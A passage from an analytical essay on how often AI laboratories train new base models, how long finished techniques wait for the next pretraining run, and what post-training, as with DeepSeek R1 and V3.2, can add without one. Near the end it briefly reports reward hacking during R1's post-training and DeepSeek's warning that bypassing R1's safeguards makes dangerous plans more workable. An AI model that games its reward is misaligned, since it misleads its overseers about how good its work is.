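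Brockman's two years refer to the research that went into the model, not the length of the run or the time since the last one. GPT-4o was released just under two years before April 2026, so the figure fits the view that OpenAI's main products had used GPT-4o's base for most of that time. But Brockman named no techniques, and some of the research may have concerned post-training, so his remark is not evidence that any particular improvement waited two years.

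Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, has suggested that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are probably similar in size and might even come from the same pretraining run. In that case, OpenAI would have added the reinforcement learning later, once it had suitable chips. This is speculation, and there are good reasons to doubt that the models share a run. Brockman called GPT-5.5's base new, and the test with dates of death suggests that its original pretraining data ran to the end of 2024, which is probably too late for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

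It is also unclear when GPT-5.5's pretraining ended. According to a press report of 24 March 2026, Spud had only recently finished pretraining. If OpenAI had finished that week, it would have had about 30 days for post-training, safety tests and the launch. A commenter in *GPT-5.5 released* argued that this would have required an unprecedented rush, and that pretraining had probably ended earlier.

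Other evidence suggests that pretraining ended earlier. On 11 March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was training a model at its site in Abilene, Texas, that he hoped would be the best in the world. *Semiconductors & Advanced Manufacturing* (2026), from the newsletter Signal Hub, relays a claim by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that OpenAI pretrained GPT-5.5 on Nvidia's older Hopper chips and used the newer Blackwell chips only for post-training. If Patel is right, and Altman was referring to GPT-5.5 and the Blackwell cluster, post-training had begun by 11 March. However, Patel's claim is second-hand and Altman's remark is ambiguous. The safest reading is that pretraining was over by 24 March, and no public source shows how long before.

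### Does GPT-6 Astra have a new base?

OpenAI's descriptions of Astra's training suggest a new base model but don't confirm one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The company also told reporters that Astra came from its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

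In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether Astra was a new pretrain. Brockman replied that OpenAI was not discussing internal details or architecture, and that this was its first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. The GPU count doesn't show whether Astra was a new pretrain, because a company can also call a large round of reinforcement learning a training run. OpenAI and Nvidia had said that GPT-5.5 trained on a cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips, but according to Patel they were referring only to post-training.

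Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5 at its launch. The higher price suggests a larger model, which would normally need a new pretraining run, although a company can also charge more because a model is better. Overall, Astra probably has a new base model, but OpenAI has not said so.

### How long are the intervals?

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 nine months after GPT-4o, and GPT-5.5 fourteen months after GPT-4.5. If only the bases behind OpenAI's main products count, which excludes GPT-4.5, the interval from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 is 23 months. If GPT-5.2 had a new base, that interval splits into one of 19 months and one of four months. Astra would add another of a little over four months.

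These figures use release dates because OpenAI doesn't publish when it freezes a model's design, which can be long before release. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman recalled that GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022, but OpenAI didn't launch it until March 2023. Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4's training, so the run must have started around May 2022, some ten months before launch. If OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 a month or two after pretraining ended, its design freeze was much closer to its release date than GPT-4's was.

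Astra's short interval deserves particular caution for this reason. OpenAI delayed the launch to add safety testing, which did not change the date of the freeze. It may also have started Astra's training run before releasing GPT-5.5.

### What is known about Google and Anthropic

Outside evidence that Gemini 3 has a new base is fairly strong. Patel and colleagues report that Google trained it entirely on its own TPU chips, as it had every earlier Gemini. They present it as proof that TPUs can handle the pretraining of a frontier model, which would make little sense if Gemini 3 had reused an old base. They give no dates for the run. No known public statement from Google establishes whether Gemini 4 has a new base or when it was pretrained.

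Anthropic's pretraining history is just as hard to reconstruct. The same article reports that the company trained Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on several kinds of hardware, including TPUs, but doesn't separate pretraining from later stages. It therefore doesn't show which of Anthropic's models share a base.

The main evidence of a new base model for the Mythos class, Anthropic's largest models, is again the price. Anthropic listed Mythos at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.7. That suggests a much larger model and therefore a new base, but this is an outside inference. According to the system card, Anthropic decided on 24 February 2026 to deploy Mythos internally, so pretraining must have ended before then, possibly many months before. The end date is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate an interval.

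### Why the interval is longer than the run

OpenAI has usually wanted its next base to be much bigger than the last, and much of the wait is for enough chips. Members of the GPT-4.5 team explained in their discussion of the run that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase, which made GPT-4.5 a tenfold step. Suppose each model needs k times the compute of the one before, and the laboratory's computing capacity grows r-fold a year. If the length of a run and its share of the chips stay the same, then

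interval in years = ln k / ln r.

A hundredfold step takes two years if capacity grows tenfold a year, which You told Transformer was unrealistic. It takes 2.9 years at fivefold growth, which he thought might be feasible. At that fivefold rate, a tenfold step takes 17 months and a threefold step takes eight. The interval therefore depends partly on how much bigger the laboratory wants the next model to be. GPT-5 broke with the convention because OpenAI gave it less pretraining than GPT-4.5.

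You also estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 50 times GPT-4's compute, would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. He estimated that such a run would have tied up about half of the company's GPUs for three months, and called this "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI needed them for customers and experiments. By one estimate, 44% of OpenAI's compute goes to serving users.

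New chips arrive gradually, and a laboratory has to make each new generation work reliably before risking a long run on it. Brockman told Kantrowitz that he had spent most of the previous 18 months on GPU infrastructure and on helping teams scale up for large runs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that, after Astra's launch, Nvidia's chief executive wrote of plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for what comes next. If OpenAI wants to use all of them in its next run, it has to wait until they are installed.

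Labs may also delay a new base model because they lack suitable chips to serve it to customers. Some LessWrong commenters argue that OpenAI had little reason to build a much larger flagship before it had enough Blackwell systems. The chips in a Blackwell rack can share 14 to 20 terabytes of fast memory, compared with roughly one terabyte in an older eight-chip server, and a very large model is slow or expensive to run when split across many small servers. GPT-4.5's high price is consistent with this argument. A critic replied that DeepSeek had served V3 efficiently on groups of 320 older chips, so good engineering can overcome at least part of the problem.

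### The work before the run

The discussion of GPT-4.5 is the best public account of how much preparation a run can take. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the team could not have trained the model on the software it had used for GPT-4. No single cluster had enough chips, so the engineers had to make training work across several clusters. They also changed how the system tracked the state of the run. The team had to combine many separate projects in a short time. Before committing to the full run, it also did the very large trial runs mentioned earlier.

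Some problems surfaced only after the run had started. At one point the team's status tracker showed about two years to completion, and the estimate kept falling as the engineers fixed faults. One bug was easy to dismiss because it caused a crash only once in every hundred or thousand steps, but the team kept looking until it found the cause. Tootoonchian said GPT-4.5 was at the edge of what the existing software could handle. For another tenfold increase in scale, he wanted a system that could keep running through hardware failures without constant operator attention.

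The speakers said that OpenAI had mostly been short of compute up to GPT-4. From GPT-4.5 onwards it was also short of some kinds of data, so researchers had to look for ways for models to learn more from the same text. They expected to combine many modest gains, such as 10% or 20% each. Each gain adds to the validation work before a run.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a podcast quoted by Transformer that a laboratory wants to be sure it has the right algorithms before it spends heavily on a long training run. The reported trouble with Shallotpeat suggests that even a leading laboratory can need more than one attempt to train a new base model.

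Trials use the same chips as the laboratories' other work, and reinforcement learning has used a growing share of them since late 2024. Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) that pretraining was still improving but that the laboratories were concentrating on increasing the compute for reinforcement learning. For a while, reinforcement learning offered gains comparable to those from a new base model at a small fraction of the cost, so postponing a new base model was sensible as well as necessary. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI lacked the compute even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. The company had already closed its video product to concentrate on its GPT models.

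These activities can overlap. A laboratory with enough people and chips can prepare data for one base while it pretrains another and post-trains a third. The interval between new bases can then be shorter than the time one base takes to go from first experiment to release. GPT-5.5 and Astra, which launched four months apart, may be an example. If both had new bases, OpenAI must have started some of Astra's preparation before it finished GPT-5.5.

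## How long would a finished technique wait for the next run?

Suppose a laboratory freezes the design of a new base model every T months, and its researchers finish validating a technique at a random time between freezes. The wait until the next freeze is then equally likely to be anything from zero to T months, so it averages T/2. Laboratories don't publish this wait, so the figures below are worked examples, not measurements.

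GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 were released 14 months apart. If freezes come at the same interval, a finished technique waits seven months on average for the next one. If training then takes three months, and post-training and release take two, the average technique reaches users 12 months after validation ends. The delay ranges from five months for a technique finished just before a freeze to 19 months for one finished just after. With eight months of validation, as in the earlier example, the full lag averages 20 months, and the wait for the freeze makes up about a third of it.

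### Uneven intervals

Real schedules are less regular than this, and irregularity makes the average wait longer. Suppose the gaps between freezes alternate between 4 and 20 months. The average gap is 12 months, and regular gaps of that length would give an average wait of six. But the long gaps fill five-sixths of the calendar, so five out of six techniques become ready during a long gap and wait ten months on average. The rest wait two months on average. The overall figure is

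(5/6) × 10 + (1/6) × 2 = 8.7 months.

Probability theorists call this the inspection paradox or the waiting-time paradox, and they usually explain it with passengers who turn up at a bus stop without checking the timetable. Pal, Kostinski and Reuveni (2021), in *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting*, derive the general formula:

average wait = E[T²] / (2E[T]) = (E[T]/2) × (1 + CV²).

Here E[T] is the average gap, E[T²] is the average of the squared gaps, and CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. CV² is never negative, so a regular schedule has the shortest wait for a given average gap.

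| Gaps between freezes | Average gap (months) | Average wait (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Alternating 8 and 16 | 12 | 6.7 |
| Alternating 4 and 20 | 12 | 8.7 |
| Completely random | 12 | 12.0 |

In the last row, a freeze is equally likely in any week, however long ago the previous one was. The average wait is therefore the same whenever a technique becomes ready, even if it has just missed a freeze.

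OpenAI's record is closer to the third row than the first. If its main products changed base only with GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and Astra, the gaps between releases were 23 months and about four months. With release dates as a proxy for freeze dates, a finished technique waited about ten months on average, compared with just under seven if the releases had been evenly spaced.

One delay can also lead to another. *Waiting-time paradox in 1922* (Masuda and Hiraoka, 2020) translates an essay by the physicist Torahiko Terada, who timed trams in Tokyo and worked out why they bunched together. More passengers were waiting at each stop for a late tram, so it took longer to load and fell further behind. A late base model could be delayed further in a similar way, because researchers keep finishing techniques during the delay and each one adds to the tests before the freeze.

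### What faster validation changes

For most techniques, finishing validation a month earlier doesn't change when users get them. Suppose freezes fall in months 14 and 28, and a technique is due to finish validation in month 12. If it finishes in month 11, it waits three months for the freeze instead of two, and users get it on the same day.

A technique due to finish in the middle of month 15 would narrowly miss the first freeze. Finishing a month earlier would get it into that run, so users would receive it 14 months sooner. Because freezes are 14 months apart, saving a month makes this difference for one technique in 14, so the average gain is 14 × 1/14, or one month.

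A laboratory working on dozens of techniques would see roughly that average. Its next base model would include a few more of them, even though its release date stayed the same.

Faster validation can only shorten the lag so far, however. Cutting validation from eight months to two, a fourfold speed-up, reduces the average lag by 30%, from 20 months to 14. Instant validation would still leave 12 months: seven for the wait, three for training and two for post-training and release. To go lower, the laboratory has to shorten one of those parts. For example, freezing designs every seven months instead of every 14 would save another 3.5 months on average.

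### Several model lines

If two laboratories each freeze a design every 14 months, with schedules seven months apart, one of them freezes a design every seven months. If both know about a technique and finish validating it at the same time, the average wait until either first uses it is 3.5 months. With k laboratories on evenly staggered schedules, each freezing a design every T months, the average is T/(2k) months. The average wait at each laboratory is still T/2, so customers who stay with one laboratory don't get the technique any sooner.

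The average wait for first use is shortest when the laboratories' freeze dates are evenly staggered. If the laboratories set their dates independently, the average wait is T/(k + 1), which is 4.7 months for two lines and 2.8 for four. If they all freeze at the same time, as could happen if they are all waiting for the same new generation of chips, extra lines don't shorten the wait. Competition may instead spread the dates out. *Competitive Product Introductions in Technologically Dynamic Environments* (2007), a theoretical study of rival firms, concludes that firms can use staggered launches to set themselves apart.

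A single company can also run model lines on staggered schedules. In December 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 3 Pro, which was already on sale. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Flash*, the smaller model scored 78% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, beating Pro. TBPN Digest's *Google's Logan Kilpatrick on Gemini 3 Flash* (2025), a summary of an interview with a Google employee, attributes the result to about a month's worth of post-training innovations that Flash included but Google had not yet added to Pro when Pro shipped. Towards AI's *Gemini 3 Flash is 3x Faster and 4x Cheaper than Pro* gives a similar explanation and predicts an update to Pro.

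Had Flash's advantage come from a new kind of attention instead, Pro would normally have had to wait for its own next run.

### The age of a design in service

The schedule also determines how old a design is while people are using it. In the 14-month example, a base model reaches users 5 months after its design is frozen, and its successor replaces it 14 months later. The design is therefore 5 months old when people start using the model and 19 months old when the model is replaced.

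How far a model's methods fall behind depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, the middle of the range discussed earlier, the best methods known are 1.6 times as efficient as the model's own when it is released and 5.7 times as efficient when it is replaced. By then, a laboratory starting from scratch could in theory match the old base model with less than a fifth of the compute.

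| Algorithmic progress | Gap at release (design 5 months old) | Gap at replacement (19 months old) |
|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| 3× a year | 1.6× | 5.7× |
| 6× a year | 2.1× | 17× |

These gaps overstate the loss, because the calculation treats all progress as unavailable until the next run. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when companies should adopt AI, faces the same problem with installed systems. It uses a number, ρ, for the exposure of an installed system to later progress: a modular system captures much of that progress, and one that is expensive to upgrade captures little. Applied to a base model, the idea gives

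gap = 3^((1 − ρ) × age in years),

where ρ is the share of later progress, on a logarithmic scale, that developers can add without a new run. For a design 19 months old, the gap is 5.7× if ρ is zero, 2.4× if it is a half and 1.2× if it is nine-tenths.

Nobody has measured ρ for a frontier model, but there are reasons to think it is well above zero. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay that draws on experience in the field, names two algorithmic advances from the preceding three years as truly important: reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and mid-training. Developers can apply both to an existing base model. The essay counts QK-norm (a way of stabilising attention), finer-grained experts and perhaps the Muon optimizer as minor advances, and these normally need a new run. It argues that better data had a far greater effect than most of these changes.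 Data improvements have to wait for a new run only if they change the bulk of the pretraining text.

Experiments give the essay some support. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes only about 10% of the total improvement at 2023 compute levels to innovations that work equally well at any scale. Most of the rest came from changes that current frontier models already have, so the yearly rate for techniques they still lack could be well below 3×.

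Scale could also make the gap larger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* normally assumes that new methods give the same gain at every level of compute, but it considers a version in which the gain grows with compute. If that version is right, a frontier laboratory loses more by using an old design than the average rate suggests. The study does not settle the question, because that would take evidence from models trained at very different scales.

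MIRI's range of 16× to 60× a year is too high for this calculation because it includes post-training. Even the low end of 16× a year would put a 19-month-old design about 80-fold behind.

### When laboratories move the freeze

The model so far treats freeze dates as fixed, but laboratories choose them and can hold one back for a valuable technique. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the gain. Suppose the new base model, without the late technique, is worth a tenfold increase in compute over the old one, and that benefits grow with the logarithm of compute. Holding the freeze back by d months costs users d months of the whole improvement. In return, they have the late technique for the 14 − d months until the next base model, which still arrives on its original date. The delay pays if

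d × ln 10 < (14 − d) × ln f,

where f is the technique's gain in compute efficiency. A technique that doubles efficiency justifies a delay of up to 3.2 months. A 10% gain justifies about 17 days, and a 20% gain about a month. The GPT-4.5 team expected future progress to come from many gains of about this size, so most techniques that miss a freeze by more than a few weeks would have to wait for the next one. The calculation also leaves out idle chips and lost customers, both of which make a delay less attractive.

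Delaying a run to wait for general progress makes even less sense. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) calculates when waiting for a better computer is quicker than starting at once. If computing power doubles every 18 months, waiting helps only with jobs that would take more than 26 months on today's machines. At Epoch's rates, the threshold is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch's limit on run length and nearly three times the length of a typical frontier run.

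Business research suggests that a fixed calendar isn't generally the best policy for releasing new products. *Timing Successive Product Introductions with Demand Diffusion and Stochastic Technology Improvement* models a firm that pays a fixed cost for each new generation while the available technology improves at random. It proves that the firm should launch when conditions cross a threshold, and uses this result to help explain the timing of IBM's mainframes. The model is for durable goods, so it only partly fits a service that people rent by the month or by the token.

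A threshold can greatly shorten the wait for an exceptional technique, since a large enough gain can trigger a new run by itself. It helps ordinary techniques much less. Suppose a laboratory freezes its design whenever it has seven new techniques of equal value, and one becomes ready every two months. The last technique doesn't wait at all and the earliest waits 12 months, so the average wait is six months. Under a fixed 14-month schedule, the average would be seven months.

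Flexible dates can make finished techniques wait longer. According to *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* (2021), a firm expecting an imminent improvement may hesitate to commit to the current technology, even though it can't know when the breakthrough will come. If a laboratory postpones a freeze for this reason, the techniques it has already validated wait too, and the gaps between its runs become less even.

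GPT-4.5's schedule seems to have depended more on hardware than on any one technique. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-generated notes on OpenAI's discussion of the run, quotes a speaker saying the project began when the team knew "a big new cluster" was coming. The team started the run with issues unresolved because it didn't want to delay unreasonably. A laboratory that has tied its run to the arrival of new chips can't move the freeze much earlier, and each week of delay leaves expensive equipment unused for its main purpose.

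### Changes during the run and work timed for a freeze

Some changes can be made after training has begun. Marin, an open-source project, changed the architecture of a 32-billion-parameter model about two-fifths of the way through training. The model's prediction error had been jumping sharply, and by step 80,000, after 2.7 trillion tokens, the team could no longer control the jumps. The team had already tried limiting the size of each weight adjustment and skipping bad steps. It then rebuilt the optimizer's records, which helped for only a few thousand steps. Switching to the Muon optimizer also failed, although the team thought Muon might have needed more tuning.

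The team then added QK-norm, which stops some values inside attention from growing too large, and continued training from the existing weights. The error rose at first but came back down within about 10 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the model's total training, and the sharp jumps disappeared. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) mentions "several mid-run architectural transitions", but the team documents only this one in its own account.

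QK-norm was already well known, and the team had left it out because a smaller model had trained well without it. Adding it during the run was therefore an emergency repair, not a new discovery reaching users early, but it shows that a freeze isn't always final. OpenAI also made changes during GPT-4.5's run. Deciphr AI's notes quote a team member who said some of them worked better than expected, though the notes don't identify any as a change of architecture.

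Allowing a change a month into training has the same effect as moving the freeze a month closer to release. The average wait is still seven months, but only two months of training remain, so the average time from validation to release falls from 12 months to 11.

Some choices may have to be made well before training starts. According to the same notes, the model's designers and the engineers who built its computing systems began working closely together six to nine months before the run, and this work shaped the architecture. If a feature has to be settled six months before training, a new technique for that part of the model takes an average of 18 months to reach users after validation, rather than 12.

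Techniques may also not become ready at random, because researchers usually know roughly when the next run will start. Work on GPT-4.5 began about a year before its training, which gave teams time to try to get their techniques into the model. Suppose half of a laboratory's techniques become ready at random, and the other half in the last two months before a freeze. The first half wait seven months on average and the second half one month, so the average across all techniques is four months.

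The shorter wait may not mean that users get techniques any sooner. A researcher with ten months until the next freeze has little reason to finish testing in three, and if the work expands to fill the time, the time saved in waiting is spent on slower testing. Outside researchers who publish a technique usually don't know when a laboratory will freeze its next design, so T/2 is a better estimate for their work than for techniques developed in-house.

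## What can be improved without a new pretraining run?

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the following month. Both use the same base model, so DeepSeek could make R1's improvements without waiting for a new pretraining run. The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the additional training in enough detail to follow.

### Reinforcement learning on a fixed base

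DeepSeek started with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which it trained only on tasks with answers that a program can check. A maths problem has a known final answer, and a coding problem comes with tests that a correct solution passes. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. In the simplest case, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

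advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to write a worked solution for the model to copy. If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question.

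R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and the required format, so the model developed these habits because they helped it solve the problems.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 more examples, fine-tuned on those, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. The table compares R1 with the original V3, which had the same base but more conventional post-training.

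| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% |
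| Chinese SimpleQA | 68.0% | 63.7% |

The largest gains came in maths and contest programming, where a program can check answers quickly. Software repair improved much less. DeepSeek explains that evaluating each attempt takes a long time, so it had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks.

All of this training, including R1-Zero, took 147,000 GPU hours, or about 5.5% of what V3's pretraining used. That figure leaves out earlier experiments on a smaller model.

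### A larger post-training budget

DeepSeek spent much more on post-training for V3.2 than for the original V3. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the post-training budget exceeded 10% of the pretraining cost. If that refers to V3's original pretraining run, the budget was more than 266,000 GPU hours, compared with 5,000 for the original V3's post-training.

V3.2's scores don't isolate the effect of this spending, because DeepSeek had also changed the model's attention mechanism through continued pretraining. A variant called V3.2-Speciale allows a cleaner comparison. It has the same base as V3.2, but DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning tasks, reduced the penalty for long answers, and added data and a reward method for mathematical proofs. The table gives each model's score and, in brackets, its average answer length in thousands of tokens.

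| Test | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1% (16) | 96.0% (23) |
| HMMT February 2025 (competition maths) | 92.5% (19) | 99.2% (27) |
| Codeforces | 2,386 (42) | 2,701 (77) |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% (7) | 85.7% (16) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.1% (21) | 30.6% (35) |

Speciale did better on every test but wrote 40% to 130% more, so some of the improvement comes from extra computation each time someone uses the model. DeepSeek kept the stricter length penalty for the standard V3.2 to reduce cost and delay.

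The choice of training tasks matters as well as the amount of training. DeepSeek built 1,827 artificial environments in which a model has to use tools, for example to plan a trip within a complicated budget. Reinforcement learning only in these environments substantially improved V3.2's scores on three tests of tool use. Training only on search and coding tasks did not improve those scores. A laboratory can build new environments at any time, so this progress doesn't depend on the pretraining schedule.

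### Why GPT-5 needed less pretraining

OpenAI seems to have relied on the same approach for GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until about September 2024. New reasoning methods then made additional post-training much more valuable. Epoch estimates that these methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

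Epoch supposes, for example, that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would give equal performance, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch says that it had limited data for the tenfold figure and that the saving varies by benchmark. The dollar amounts are even less certain, because Epoch suggests in a footnote to the same article that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than the roughly $500 million spent on Grok 4. The example also covers only the final training run, and OpenAI's total research spending was probably higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

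The new methods let OpenAI use less compute, but it could instead have applied them to GPT-4.5's larger base and aimed for an even better model. Epoch thinks this would have taken too long. During reinforcement learning the model has to write huge numbers of answers, and a larger model writes them more slowly and at greater cost, which also makes it more expensive to run the experiments needed to find a good training recipe. OpenAI also needed time to collect suitable tasks and data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and some people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023.

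Epoch's account is an outside inference. Epoch also considers that OpenAI may have wanted a model that was cheap to serve, but gives this explanation less weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then trained a smaller one to imitate it (distillation).

The saving was partly temporary. If post-training starts at 1% of the pretraining budget, tripling it adds only 2% to the total. But Epoch cites an estimate that laboratories could increase this kind of training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would match pretraining after eight months, and tripling it then would double the total cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, expected a return to larger pretraining runs for a similar reason, writing in a post quoted by Transformer that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

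Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI later described Astra's training run as its largest ever, which is consistent with that prediction, but the company hasn't said how much of the compute went into pretraining.

While post-training remains the cheaper way to improve a model, techniques that need a new base wait longer, even as users see frequent improvements.

### Changes to how a model runs

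Inference changes avoid even the post-training run. Many of them make a model cheaper or faster without making it more capable.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.7 and 0.8. Four bits can represent 16 values, so the developer might allow −0.7, −0.6 and so on up to 0.8, and round a weight of 0.234 to 0.2. V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at eight bits each and about 336 gigabytes at four. A developer can quickly quantize a finished model, but the rounding errors can reduce accuracy, so DeepSeek prepared V4 for its 4-bit format during post-training.

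Speculative decoding lets a language model generate text faster. The model normally runs once for each token and spends much of each run moving weights out of memory. Speculative decoding adds a small, fast component that guesses one or more tokens ahead, and the main model checks the guesses in a single run. If the component guesses one token ahead and the main model accepts 80% of the guesses, each run produces 1.8 tokens on average. With a suitable rule for accepting guesses, speculative decoding doesn't change the quality of the answers.

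V3 had a guessing component because DeepSeek had included multi-token prediction in its pretraining, and DeepSeek later used the component to speed up the reinforcement learning for R1. That early choice made the inference method easier to adopt here, but developers can also add the method to an existing base model by training a separate guessing model.

Tools can make a model more capable as well as cheaper to use. V3.2 scored 25.1% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 40.8% as a search agent, looking things up over many steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 13.7% to 32.0%. But some of V3.2's skill with search came from post-training, which included about 50,000 search tasks.

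Managing the context produced a similar gain on its own. V3.2 can handle 128,000 tokens at once. On BrowseComp, a test that requires long searches for obscure facts, in more than 20% of the cases the model reached that limit before it could finish. Its score was 51.4%. DeepSeek then tried several ways to free up space whenever the model had used 80% of its context.

Summarising the work so far and restarting from the summary raised the score to as much as 60.2%, with the model taking an average of 364 steps. A simpler method deleted the entire history of tool calls and let the model carry on searching, which raised the score by 16.2 points to 67.6% with the same weights. Running several independent searches and choosing the one with the fewest steps did about as well, but used many more steps in total.

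The model gains the extra points by using more compute on the hard cases, and DeepSeek warns that comparisons between models should count this compute. Still, the method needed no training, and DeepSeek could have offered it to users right after testing it.

Other software can slow such changes down. V3.2 keeps its earlier reasoning while it uses tools, and drops it when the user sends a new message. Some agent programs pass tool results to the model as if they were user messages, so it drops its reasoning after every tool result. DeepSeek recommends using V3.2 without its reasoning mode in those programs. Users don't get the full benefit until someone updates the programs.

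### Post-training has a schedule too

Forethought seems right to say only that fine-tuning "perhaps" applies at once, because large rounds of post-training share many features with a pretraining run. R1-Zero trained for 198 hours, or just over eight days, on 512 chips, and R1 took roughly another 80 hours. Both used much less compute than DeepSeek later used for V3.2, which it improved over months as it extended the reinforcement learning.

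Leading American laboratories publish little about how long these runs take. The clues about GPT-5.5 suggest that its post-training, testing and launch together took at least six weeks, if post-training had begun by 11 March.

Adding chips can speed up this training only so far, because the model has to write its answers before it can learn from them. R1-Zero went through about 650 rounds of writing and learning, averaging 18 minutes each. Its longest answers could run to 65,536 tokens, and a model writes each answer one token at a time. If the tasks were software projects and each attempt took an hour to write, run and test, 650 rounds would take at least 27 days, however many attempts ran side by side. Developers can reduce this time by starting new attempts before the slowest ones finish, and DeepSeek suggests something similar for future training on software tasks. But the model then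 learns partly from answers that an older version of itself wrote, which can make training unstable.

Post-training also has design freezes, because later stages depend on earlier ones. For V3.2, DeepSeek first trained specialist models, as it later did for V4. It used them to write training data for the final model, then gave that model another round of reinforcement learning. Once that round is under way, researchers who find a better way to train the specialists have to repeat most of the process to use it.

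These freezes are less strict than those of a pretraining run. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's answers after 8,200 of its 10,400 training steps, and accuracy jumped. Training for qualities such as helpfulness had to be kept short, though. No program can check these qualities, so DeepSeek trained a second model to score them. Too much training against those scores led to reward hacking, in which the model finds ways to score well without doing better work, so DeepSeek used them in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second round.

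Safety tests add further time before release, as when OpenAI delayed Astra for extra testing. These tests have to follow post-training, because that is when many of the relevant abilities appear. DeepSeek notes that if someone bypasses R1's safeguards, the model's better reasoning can make dangerous plans more workable. A new round of reinforcement learning can therefore make earlier test results out of date, even though the base model hasn't changed.

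Even with these delays, post-training techniques reach users much sooner. Suppose a laboratory starts a new round of reinforcement learning every three months, which is also the gap between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. A finished technique waits a month and a half on average for the next round. Training and testing take another month each, so the technique reaches users after an average of three and a half months. In the earlier example, techniques that need a new base model took 12 months.

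### What a new base still provides

DeepSeek's main criticism of V3.2 is that it knows less about the world than leading proprietary models. Its report attributes this gap to "fewer total training FLOPs", and DeepSeek planned to close it with more pretraining compute.

Reinforcement learning doubled V3's score on competition maths, but the resulting model, R1, correctly answered only 30.1% of SimpleQA's factual questions, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o and 47.0% for OpenAI's o1. R1 did worse than V3 on the Chinese version. This is to be expected, because a reward can strengthen a correct chain of reasoning that the model happens to produce, but the model can't work out an obscure date or name by reasoning harder.

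V4 followed the plan, and its pretraining took about three times as much compute as V3's, based on the number of weights active for each token and the number of training tokens. Search tools can partly substitute for more pretraining, as the results on Humanity's Last Exam suggest, but looking up each fact takes time, and a model needs enough knowledge to search for the right thing.

DeepSeek also reports that V3.2 needs longer answers than Gemini 3 Pro to reach the same quality. V3.2-Speciale nearly matched Gemini on Codeforces, with a rating of 2,701 against 2,708, but used 77,000 tokens per problem to Gemini's 22,000. DeepSeek hopes to narrow this gap by making the model's reasoning more efficient. A stronger base model might also help, but this comparison can't show that because the two models also differ in post-training.

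### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

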